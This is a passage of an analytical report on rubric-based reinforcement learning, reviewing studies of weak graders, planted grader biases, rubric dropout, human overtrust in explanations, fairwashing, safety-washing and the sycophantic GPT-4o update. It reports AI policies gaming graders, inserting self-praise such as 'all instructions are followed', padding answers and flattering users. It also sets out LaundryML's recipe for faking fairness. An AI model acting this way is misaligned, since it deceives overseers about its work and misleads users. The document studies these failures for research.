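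Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel. The panel periodically graded the policy's responses using the same criteria and grading instructions as the training grader, but its grades never affected training. Any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward therefore comes from the difference in graders.

The researchers acknowledge that the panel's verdicts aren't ground truth. They compared every grader's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on a separate, fixed set of responses, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The panel members scored 79 to 81, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, was only a few points behind, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

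The next table compares the two training graders with the panel. The middle columns describe responses from the untrained policy, and the last column gives the result of training.

| Subject and grader | Agreement with the panel | Criteria wrongly credited | Criteria wrongly refused | New credit that the whole panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
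| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Small error rates add up over a whole rubric, as with OpenAI's graders. If its errors are independent, a grader that agrees with the panel 82.9% of the time will match the panel on all ten criteria of a rubric in only about 15% of cases (0.829¹⁰). At 92.1% agreement, the figure is about 44%. The medical rubrics in one sample averaged 26 criteria, and at that length the figures fall to less than 1% and about 12%. Errors probably aren't independent, since one confusing response can mislead a grader on several criteria at once, so the true figures should be somewhat higher.

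The last column of the table reports what the researchers call the exploitation rate. For each prompt and criterion, they checked whether the training grader credited the policy's current response but had not credited its response 25 training steps earlier. They counted this new credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. The rate is the share of new credit, by weight, that is incorrect:

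exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion and 0 otherwise. If the policy gains ten equally weighted credits and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. The rate counts only new credit because that reflects what training is currently teaching. It is a conservative estimate, since a credit that two panel members reject and one accepts doesn't count as incorrect.

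A grader that agrees with the panel 82.9% of the time can still start at a rate of 39% because the untrained policy met few criteria, about 29% by weight in a medical sample. Out of 100 criteria, the weak grader would miss 6.8 of the 29 that were met and wrongly credit 10.3 others, so about a third of its roughly 32.5 credits would be wrong. The same calculation gives about 16% for the strong grader. In medicine, the strong grader's rate stayed close to what its initial errors predict, while the weak grader's rose to about twice its predicted level.

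The policies trained with the weak grader still improved. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and finished at 0.36. The score on HealthBench, which uses medical rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The strong grader's policy reached 0.319 and stayed near it. An auditor who saw only the training reward would have missed the decline, because that reward peaked at or near the end in all four runs.

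The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models about two and five times as large. Both scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### The same mistakes, more often

The researchers collected 53,447 incorrect credits and sorted them into three kinds of error, which turned out to be almost equally common.

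In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader passed a response that met only some of them. For example, a response that lists two symptoms passes a criterion that asks for three. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the response never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation when the response gives only the recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader matched too loosely. For example, one criterion requires a statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, but a grader might accept a general remark about blood changes.

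The grading instructions required the grader to fail any criterion with an unmet part, unless the parts were only a list of examples. So when the grader passed a compound criterion that was only partly met, it broke a written rule, which is a failure of congruence in Fuller's sense. An auditor with the rule and the verdicts could prove the violation.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both, in both subjects and throughout training. An auditor can therefore guess from the wording which criteria graders are likely to misapply. A criterion that joins two requirements with "and" is an obvious candidate, since the most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was to accept one requirement and ignore the other. However, GPT-5.4 described each error from the graders' written explanations, and a smaller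 model sorted the descriptions, so the categories depend on stated reasons that may not have caused the verdicts.

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so the researchers also devised a measure that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. Then they computed how probable the policy found those same responses with and without the rubric in view:

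gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

The average is taken over tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in. The gap is normally negative because the policy had the rubric in its prompt when it wrote the responses. It moves toward zero as what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak grader, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, then stalled or fell while the training reward kept climbing. A developer can therefore use the gap to tell roughly when to stop training, without a better grader. But the gap is measured against the rubric, so a developer can't use it to find faults in the rubric itself.

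In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric, about twice the score of the policy trained with the weak grader and prompted without the rubric. The comparison favors the untrained policy, because many criteria state facts that the answer should contain. Still, even a small model could act on the rubric when given it, whereas in training it could learn only from the grader's verdicts.

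### A bias that nobody wrote down

A real grader has many quirks at once, and nobody can observe a response's true quality directly, so researchers struggle to trace a policy's habit to one quirk. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the quirk themselves:

training reward = ordinary grader's score + 0.5 × b

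A second judge sets b to 1 if it detects a chosen feature in the response and to 0 otherwise. The four features are particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise and a particular layout. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with one feature at a time, separately on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, for a total of eight settings.

In six of the eight cases, the policy found and exploited the feature. The training reward kept rising while the ordinary grader's score leveled off or fell. The policy did not exploit blessing phrases in the instruction-following data or the layout in HealthBench. The researchers suspect these features are so rare in those settings that the policy would have needed much longer to find them.

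| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

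The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in good responses and in poor ones before exploitation began. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both. Within each dataset, the policy found a feature sooner when it was already more common in good responses, probably because ordinary training spread the two together. This pattern rests on only six cases, but an auditor checking at step 400 would have found nothing wrong with either self-praise run.

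The damage varied by exploited feature. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and a policy that Wang and colleagues trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, worse than the untrained model. The policies with the other two exploited features scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly better than the untrained model.

Six out of eight is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary training. The bonus was large, given that the researchers counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success, and a natural quirk may add much less. But the experiment does show that the text of the criteria can be useless for telling a sound run from a corrupted one, because they were the same with and without the planted bias and none of them mentioned it.

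Training logs were far more informative. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that read the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics but knew nothing about the planted features. The agent's best version located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at one training step at a time missed three of the six cases.

### Responses that vouch for themselves

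Self-praise has also appeared without anyone planting it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Llama 4 Maverick model to follow complicated instructions. A response earned 1 if the grader found every criterion met and 0 otherwise, so one wrong verdict could decide the whole reward. Early in the work, the policy began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the grader rewarded some responses that didn't deserve it.

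Meta's researchers trained the grader on verdicts from human experts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one for whether the response was free of artifacts such as "very verbose self-evaluation" and one for whether it ended without being cut off.

The researchers report that the added criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this with printed examples and give no rates. In one example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. Without the two criteria, the policy writes the jokes, notes which requirements they meet, revises one, and prints the whole set again. With the criteria, it writes five jokes and stops.

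In a less reassuring example, a user asks for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. Under the original grader, the policy counts its exclamation points in the text and repeatedly rewrites the invitation. Under the retrained grader, it writes one clean invitation with ten exclamation points, an error that a few lines of code would have caught.

Anyone reading the revised rubrics would notice the odd criterion about verbose self-evaluation that the repair added, and could guess what the policy had been doing.

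### Making shortcuts less profitable

Adding a criterion for each trick works only for tricks that somebody has noticed. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to reduce the reward for shortcuts in general. They first measured the problem by testing the policy every 20 training steps on prompts with rubrics it had not trained on. They graded its responses twice, once with the training grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that cost 20 times as much.

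In medicine, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B as the policy, the training grader's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. A training grader that was too generous by a constant amount could not explain this pattern, because its generosity would not lower the stronger judge's score. Late in the science run, every response reached the length limit and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists, which suggests that the responses got worse rather than that the stronger judge's errors changed.

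Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed the same rise and fall with learned reward models in 2023, so a developer would not avoid it by giving up rubrics.

The remedy was to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all 16 responses to a prompt so that their rewards remained comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary may always satisfy "well-organized", but it now earns credit only when that criterion is in use.

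With half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. The score still declined, though less steeply, and in science it fell 16.4 points from its peak. Results for smaller policies were mixed, and almost all come from single runs.

With dropout, the reward at any given step ignores up to half of the published criteria, so it never quite matches the text a strict auditor would check it against. Even so, the training grader scored policies trained with and without dropout about equally on the full training rubrics, and the stronger judge scored the policy trained with dropout higher on the separate test rubrics.

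### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

A perfect grader would remove every error described so far, but a policy could still get worse in ways that no criterion covers. To separate this fault from grader error, the Scale AI researchers had the panel of three models compare responses to 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. The responses came from the original model and the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it could not.

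The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers attribute this to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to those satisfied by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and 8.6% to those about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest gain in safety disclaimers, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

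The panel in the second comparison had written criteria, although *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls the comparison "rubric-free". The panel's instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and said that a long list with several mistakes should score lower than a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so a longer response with the same error rate would score lower. In the paper's analysis, responses that met more of the criteria for including content contained more false claims but did not have a higher error rate. Part of the measured decline therefore depends on how much one objects to long answers. All three models agreed that the trained policy was worse overall, but no people made the comparison.

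The split between the two kinds of criteria matters for auditors because they can see it in the text. A random sample of 100 criteria would be enough to estimate a 90% share to within a few percentage points. Yang and colleagues print one rubric for a question about the usual age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury. Its 16 criteria ask for a brief answer, but also for a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury at least twice each. A reader could predict from this rubric alone that the policy will write too much.

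Rubrics with more criteria against errors seem to do better. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to criteria about what to avoid. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric but the original policy when judging without it in 33% of cases on HealthBench prompts, compared with 70% for the machine-written medical rubrics. The prompts also differed, so the rubrics may not explain the whole gap.

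Other omissions are much harder to see. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The response earns full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital. A reader is unlikely to notice that a criterion about continents is missing, since there is no limit to the false things a response might say.

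One method has a language model write responses that satisfy a rubric while doing the task badly, and another model revise the rubric to catch them. Its developers measured how often a rubric gave the higher score to the better of two responses, as labeled in a benchmark. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt did so 70.1% of the time. The figure rose to 71.7% when the model only described possible weaknesses before revising the rubric, and to 77.1% when it had to write responses that exploited them. A language model read the rubrics in this test, and a medical expert might find more weaknesses. But the result suggests that auditors should try to cheat a rubric as well as read it.

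A developer could cover the Paris error, and every other falsehood, with a criterion such as "The response contains no false statements." But the grader would then have to judge the truth of every claim itself, so readers could no longer predict its verdicts from the rubric's text.

### How the evidence divides between the two sides

The best evidence for critics of readable criteria comes from the pairs of runs that differed only in the grader. The rubrics were identical for both medical runs, so an auditor reading them would have had no reason to expect that the panel would end up rejecting 65% of the new credit in one and about a fifth in the other. Testing the graders before training would have revealed a difference between them, but not that the weak grader's errors would grow. Critics can add that developers have a financial reason to choose weak graders, because the grader must judge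 every response at every step.

Defenders of readable criteria can point out that nobody could have measured the exploitation rate without them, because the measurement requires a panel to judge the same named requirements as the training grader. The strong grader's results also support their case, since its error rate in medicine stayed close to what a test before training would predict. With such a grader, the criteria are a fair guide to what the policy learns to include.

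Missing criteria are evidence for both sides. They weaken the claim that a better grader makes the written criteria trustworthy, because the policy trained with the strong grader still became long-winded and, by the panel's count, less accurate. But the rubrics gave 90% of their weight to what a response included, and a reader could have objected to that before the developer trained anything.

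## Whether people trust readable rules more than they should

The critics claim that a rubric raises an auditor's confidence more than their knowledge, and testing this requires evidence about people. Researchers have run experiments on related questions, using apartment prices, zippers and exam problems rather than rubrics, but not all of these experiments measured both how confident people were and how confident they should have been.

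### The apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices. Most had help from a formula that predicted each price. The simplest version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

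People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of an eight-feature version followed theirs. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in the formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment repeated the first with prices a tenth as high, and the difference in confidence was too small to distinguish from chance.

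The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction is much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, although the cause of the error was on their screens.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw any formula, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, but only among people who received no warning. Among those warned about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference. The researchers think the visible numbers gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

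That explanation is about attention, whereas critics of readable criteria worry mostly about trust. The effect on an auditor could still be the same, since someone working through 26 criteria may not notice that a response is absurd. If the explanation is right, auditors should judge some responses themselves before opening the rubric.

The participants earned between $1.00 and $2.50 and had no particular reason to look for faults in the formula. The researchers did, and because they could see how much the formula added for a bathroom, they were able to use it to invent the three-bathroom apartment. They say this kind of debugging would have been harder with a hidden model. So the same readable rule hindered people who were only using it but helped people who were looking for a fault, which is closer to an auditor's job.

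### Data scientists and planted faults

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested readers with more training. The researchers took US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and planted six problems of the kind that data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made the model treat being 38 as a sign of a high income. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the model with software that charts how each feature affects its predictions.

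Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. Their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike in the chart, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts where the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions about it. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model ready for deployment.

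The survey also compared two kinds of chart. Some participants saw charts of a model that is readable by design, which show its actual calculation. Others saw charts that a separate program produced to explain an opaque model. People who saw the first kind read the charts more accurately and doubted the model more when the names were scrambled. This is mildly encouraging for written criteria, which are part of the reward calculation, though a chart of a complete model shows far more of the calculation than a rubric does. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and lay users misused such tools or trusted them too much.

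### Knowing what a rule is for

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, and when they later rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

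One possible cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who reads the criterion "The response contains judgmental language" knows its purpose, and could mistake that for knowing which responses the grader will mark down. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in a source's authority could strengthen the illusion of understanding. Rubrics written by physicians have that authority, and rubrics from a well-known company may too.

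In Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, people rated how well they understood devices such as zippers, and trying to explain how the devices worked was enough to lower their ratings. Applying this result to graders is extrapolation, but it suggests a simple precaution. Auditors could write down the verdict they expect on each of 20 responses before they say how well they understand a reward.

### Explanations written by language models

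More recent experiments concern the explanations that chatbots give with their answers. These are closer to what an auditor reads, since they are fluent text about a decision the reader can't observe. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers.

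In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

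| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

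In a study by Palod and colleagues, an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. The paper's own measure of false trust was highest for people who saw no explanation. Arguments on both sides gave the best result, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a seven-point gap.

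Participants felt best informed by the explanations with the least connection to the model's process. Asked whether each explanation had helped them see how the model reached its answer, they said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning. A different language model had written the one-sided arguments afterward and had played no part in producing the answers.

Explanations were more helpful in other experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with AI help. Those who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its predictions. They also agreed more often with its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%). They reported the most trust and were the most accurate group, so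 at least some of the extra trust was deserved. In a user study for *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their stated confidence by 25%. Because accuracy and confidence have different scales, readers can't tell from these figures whether the volunteers became overconfident.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation against the text. Few high school graduates can do the same with a hard physics problem. If this difference matters, a rubric published with responses and verdicts would be more like the LSAT question, while a rubric alone would be more like the physics problem. With the responses and verdicts, an auditor could check, for example, whether a response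 contains an apology, and notice if the grader got it wrong.

### Fairwashing

The explanations in these experiments came from researchers who weren't trying to hide anything, but a company might be. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as promoting the false impression that a machine-learning model respects ethical values, and presents LaundryML, a procedure for doing so.

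Suppose a company's opaque model favors men over women, and a group of customers demands to know how it decided their cases. The company first runs the model on everyone in the group and records the decisions. It then searches for a short list of if-then rules that imitates them. An honest search would look for the list that disagrees with the model least often. LaundryML looks for one that minimizes

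(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between men and women in the rate of favorable decisions. A higher β favors fairer-looking lists over more accurate ones, and λ penalizes long lists. Once the program finds the best list, it searches again without one of that list's conditions, and repeats this until it has 50 lists. The company keeps those that are at least twice as fair as the model and presents the one that agrees with the model most as the explanation.

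Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on the same census data that Kaur's team later used. Their opaque model predicted a high income for men 13 percentage points more often than for women. The chosen rule list agreed with the model for 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature for the opaque model and the least important for the list. The method worked less well on a set of criminal records, where the racial gap fell from 17 points to 8 but the list agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time.

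A rule list can agree with a model on most decisions and still show a much smaller gap between groups, because the unfairness can lie in a few decisions. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 200 of 1,000 men and 70 of 1,000 women. A rule list that differed from the model on only 72 of those 200 men would reduce the gap from 13 points to 5.8, yet it would still agree with the model for 96.4% of the people. An auditor who checked only how well the list matched the model would be reassured.

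Published reward criteria differ from such a list because the developer writes them before training and the grader works from them, whereas the company writes its list after making its decisions and could throw it away without changing any of them. The criteria would be more like the company's list if the developer published a text other than the one it used, or picked out a few good rubrics from several hundred thousand, much as the company picks one list from 50. But the deception would be easier to prove. A fairwashing company can truthfully say that its list matches 91% of its decisions, while training records could show that a rubric the developer published as its training rubric was not the one it used.

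Aïvodji and colleagues also noticed that the lists tended to match the model slightly less well for people outside the group used to fit them. An auditor who suspects fairwashing should therefore choose the test cases personally.

### The grader's own reasons

Many graders can write a reason for each verdict. Such a reason is closer to fairwashing than a criterion is, because the grader may write it after deciding. Loi's experiments with organization names already gave grounds to doubt these reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, summarizes the earlier research. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues to answer questions and left those cues out of their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models seldom mentioned a hint even when it clearly influenced their answers. Other researchers have examined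 when written reasoning guides an answer and when it only describes one already fixed. These experiments mostly concerned answers to questions, so they don't show how often a grader's reason for a verdict is wrong.

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, tried to avoid the problem by deriving rules from a grader's behavior. The graders in their experiments labeled text as harmful or harmless. In one example, a user asks how to cut off the heads of fish they are cooking, and the grader wrongly labels this harmful. A second model generates reasons for each possible verdict. A standard tool finds the words that most affected the grader's decision, here "cut off", and a third model discards any reason that those words don't support. The method then merges the remaining reasons from many cases into a short set of general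 rules.

The researchers gave these rules to about nine colleagues at IBM and rules from an older method to a similar number, then asked everyone to predict the grader's verdict on ten prompts. The first group was right 60% of the time and the second 58%, a difference that wasn't significant. The first group found its rules more useful, but that difference was barely significant, and usefulness was one of several ratings the researchers compared.

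People found a text more useful without predicting the grader more accurately, which fits the critics' account, but the study is weak evidence. It had 18 participants and no group without rules, so we can't tell whether the rules helped at all. On the study's dataset, the rules matched one grader's verdicts 74% of the time and another's 60%, so even a reader who applied them perfectly would often have been wrong. Gajcin and colleagues also say that participants struggled to understand the rules.

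### Auditors and the missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown auditors a reward rubric and its grader and measured both what the auditors believed and what was true. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether machine-written rubrics are interpretable and effective for human users, but it assesses them by their similarity to human-written ones and by how well language-model judges do with them. Neither measure requires a person to read a rubric and predict anything.

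Trained auditors might do better than the people in the existing experiments, because they are paid to find faults and can ask for more evidence. Subject knowledge also helps. In Palod and colleagues' study, among people who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. In Kaur and colleagues' study, more experienced data scientists were less eager to deploy the flawed model.

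But the 11 data scientists who missed most of the planted faults had relevant training too. If Power is right that auditors have come to examine control systems more than the work itself, a well-organized rubric might reassure a professional more than a lay reader.

The two medical training runs that Scale AI's researchers compared would be good material for a test. Both used the same rubrics, but one had a weak grader and ended with far more undeserved credit. An experimenter could assign each auditor to one of the two finished models and give half of the auditors the rubrics. All of them would see the same few sample responses and then answer the same questions about how the model will respond to new prompts, such as whether physicians will find a false claim in its answer. Physicians would then read the actual answers. Two averages would summarize the result:

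overconfidence = average of (p − y)

error = average of (p − y)²

Let p be the auditor's stated probability that an answer will be good, and let y be 1 if the physicians judge it good and 0 if not. Suppose 40% of the answers are good. If auditors say 45% on average without the rubrics and 70% with them, the rubrics have raised overconfidence from 5 percentage points to 30. The same increase from 20% to 45% would have brought auditors close to the truth. The second average shows whether the rubrics helped auditors tell good answers from bad ones. The rubrics might do that and still make auditors too optimistic overall.

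Critics would expect the rubrics to raise confidence by about the same amount for both models, since the text is identical. Defenders could reply that auditors would normally test the grader too. The experimenter could check this by giving all the auditors two hours and letting them request the grader's verdicts or run the grader on their own responses. The share of auditors who read the rubrics and then did neither would be an estimate of s in the break-even formula for publication, and the rates at which the groups discovered the weak grader would be estimates of p and q.

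A third group could receive rubrics that the developer never used, just as some participants in Kaur and colleagues' study received scrambled charts. If these auditors became as confident as those given the real rubrics, their confidence would depend little on the rubrics' content.

The experiment would need many more people than Gajcin and colleagues had. If auditors' average estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 63 people per group, or roughly 250 for the four basic combinations of model and rubric. Experienced auditors of AI systems are scarce, so a first version might have each auditor assess several models.

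## Whether publishing criteria binds developers or only improves their image

Suppose two developers publish the same sensible rubric, and both train with a grader that passes responses it should fail. One developer hasn't noticed the problem, while the other knows and publishes the rubric anyway because it will look good at the launch. Auditors who read either rubric will be equally overconfident. An outsider who tests the grader can help the developer that hasn't noticed, but the developer that knows will change only if publishing an unenforced rubric has consequences for it.

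### Safety-washing

A developer that publishes reward criteria knowing they will give false assurance is safety-washing. *Beware safety-washing*, a 2023 forum post, defines the term as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this isn't so. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", whose standard example is a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saves money on laundry. The request can be truthful, since reusing a towel does save water, but guests go wrong when they draw conclusions from it about the rest of the hotel. A developer can mislead in the same way with a rubric it really uses, if readers take it as a sign of how the company handles everything else.

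The post lists several harms, including a false sense of security, which is close to false assurance. Another is that companies lose the incentive to do the real work once they have the public's approval without it. Reward criteria seem especially open to this second harm, because enforcing them costs more than writing them. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as their training grader. If customers can't tell whether a rubric is enforced by a strong grader or a weak one, a company gains little by paying for the strong one.

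The post also describes companies that start a safety team and feature it in the media but give it little power. A developer could similarly publish a criterion prominently but give it a weight of 0.01.

Machine-learning researchers later used the word "safetywashing" more narrowly. In a meta-analysis of AI safety benchmarks across dozens of models, they found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by training a larger model and present the gain in general capability as progress on safety.

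A high rubric score can also be weak evidence that the published criteria governed training. In Scale AI's medical runs, the larger policies scored higher than the small one but gained about as much undeserved credit. A developer can make the effect of its rules clearer by also reporting the score of a model trained without them, as OpenAI did for Rule-Based Rewards. That model did nearly as well, so only the small difference can be credited to the rules.

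### The word "constitution"

Anthropic publishes a document describing how its Claude models should behave and calls it a constitution. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, compares the word with Meta's use of "oversight". In remarks to The New Yorker, reprinted in the University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, he objects that both companies borrow words that suggest "publicness and responsiveness to the public" without having the mechanisms behind them, and that they benefit from the confusion.

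Citizens can usually invoke a national constitution against their government, have a court interpret it, and take some part in amending it, but users of Claude can do none of this with Anthropic's document. Huq adds that the companies may be quite sincere. His complaint is about how the word "constitution" affects readers, so it would stand even if everyone at Anthropic used the word in good faith.

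The developers describe a more modest purpose. According to Wikipedia's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, Anthropic's announcement noted that OpenAI's Model Spec served "a similar function". OpenAI has said it wants the Model Spec to give "a clearer window" into its aims in training and evaluating ChatGPT. People can see those aims without gaining any rights over them, so this description promises much less than "constitution" does.

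Both companies also released their documents under a CC0 license, which lets anyone copy and rewrite the text. A rival or a university could train a model on an amended version, but the license gives nobody outside Anthropic a say in what Anthropic trains on. A Lawfare analysis published the day the constitution was released argued that its significance would depend on how much it changes the model's behavior and on who helps shape it. Huq's objection concerns the second factor.

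It is hard to judge from what Anthropic publishes how much the document changes behavior. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) notes that the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the public report released with the model, doesn't mention Constitutional AI. The card emphasizes reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. Constitutional AI is a form of AI feedback, so Anthropic may well have used its principles to train the model, but a reader of the card couldn't tell how much they mattered.

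An auditor can deal with Huq's objection by ignoring the title "constitution" and treating the document as a statement of intended behavior. This doesn't help a member of the public who has never heard of reward models and assumes that a constitution constrains the company that wrote it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes a model that tried to please people by flattering them, validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

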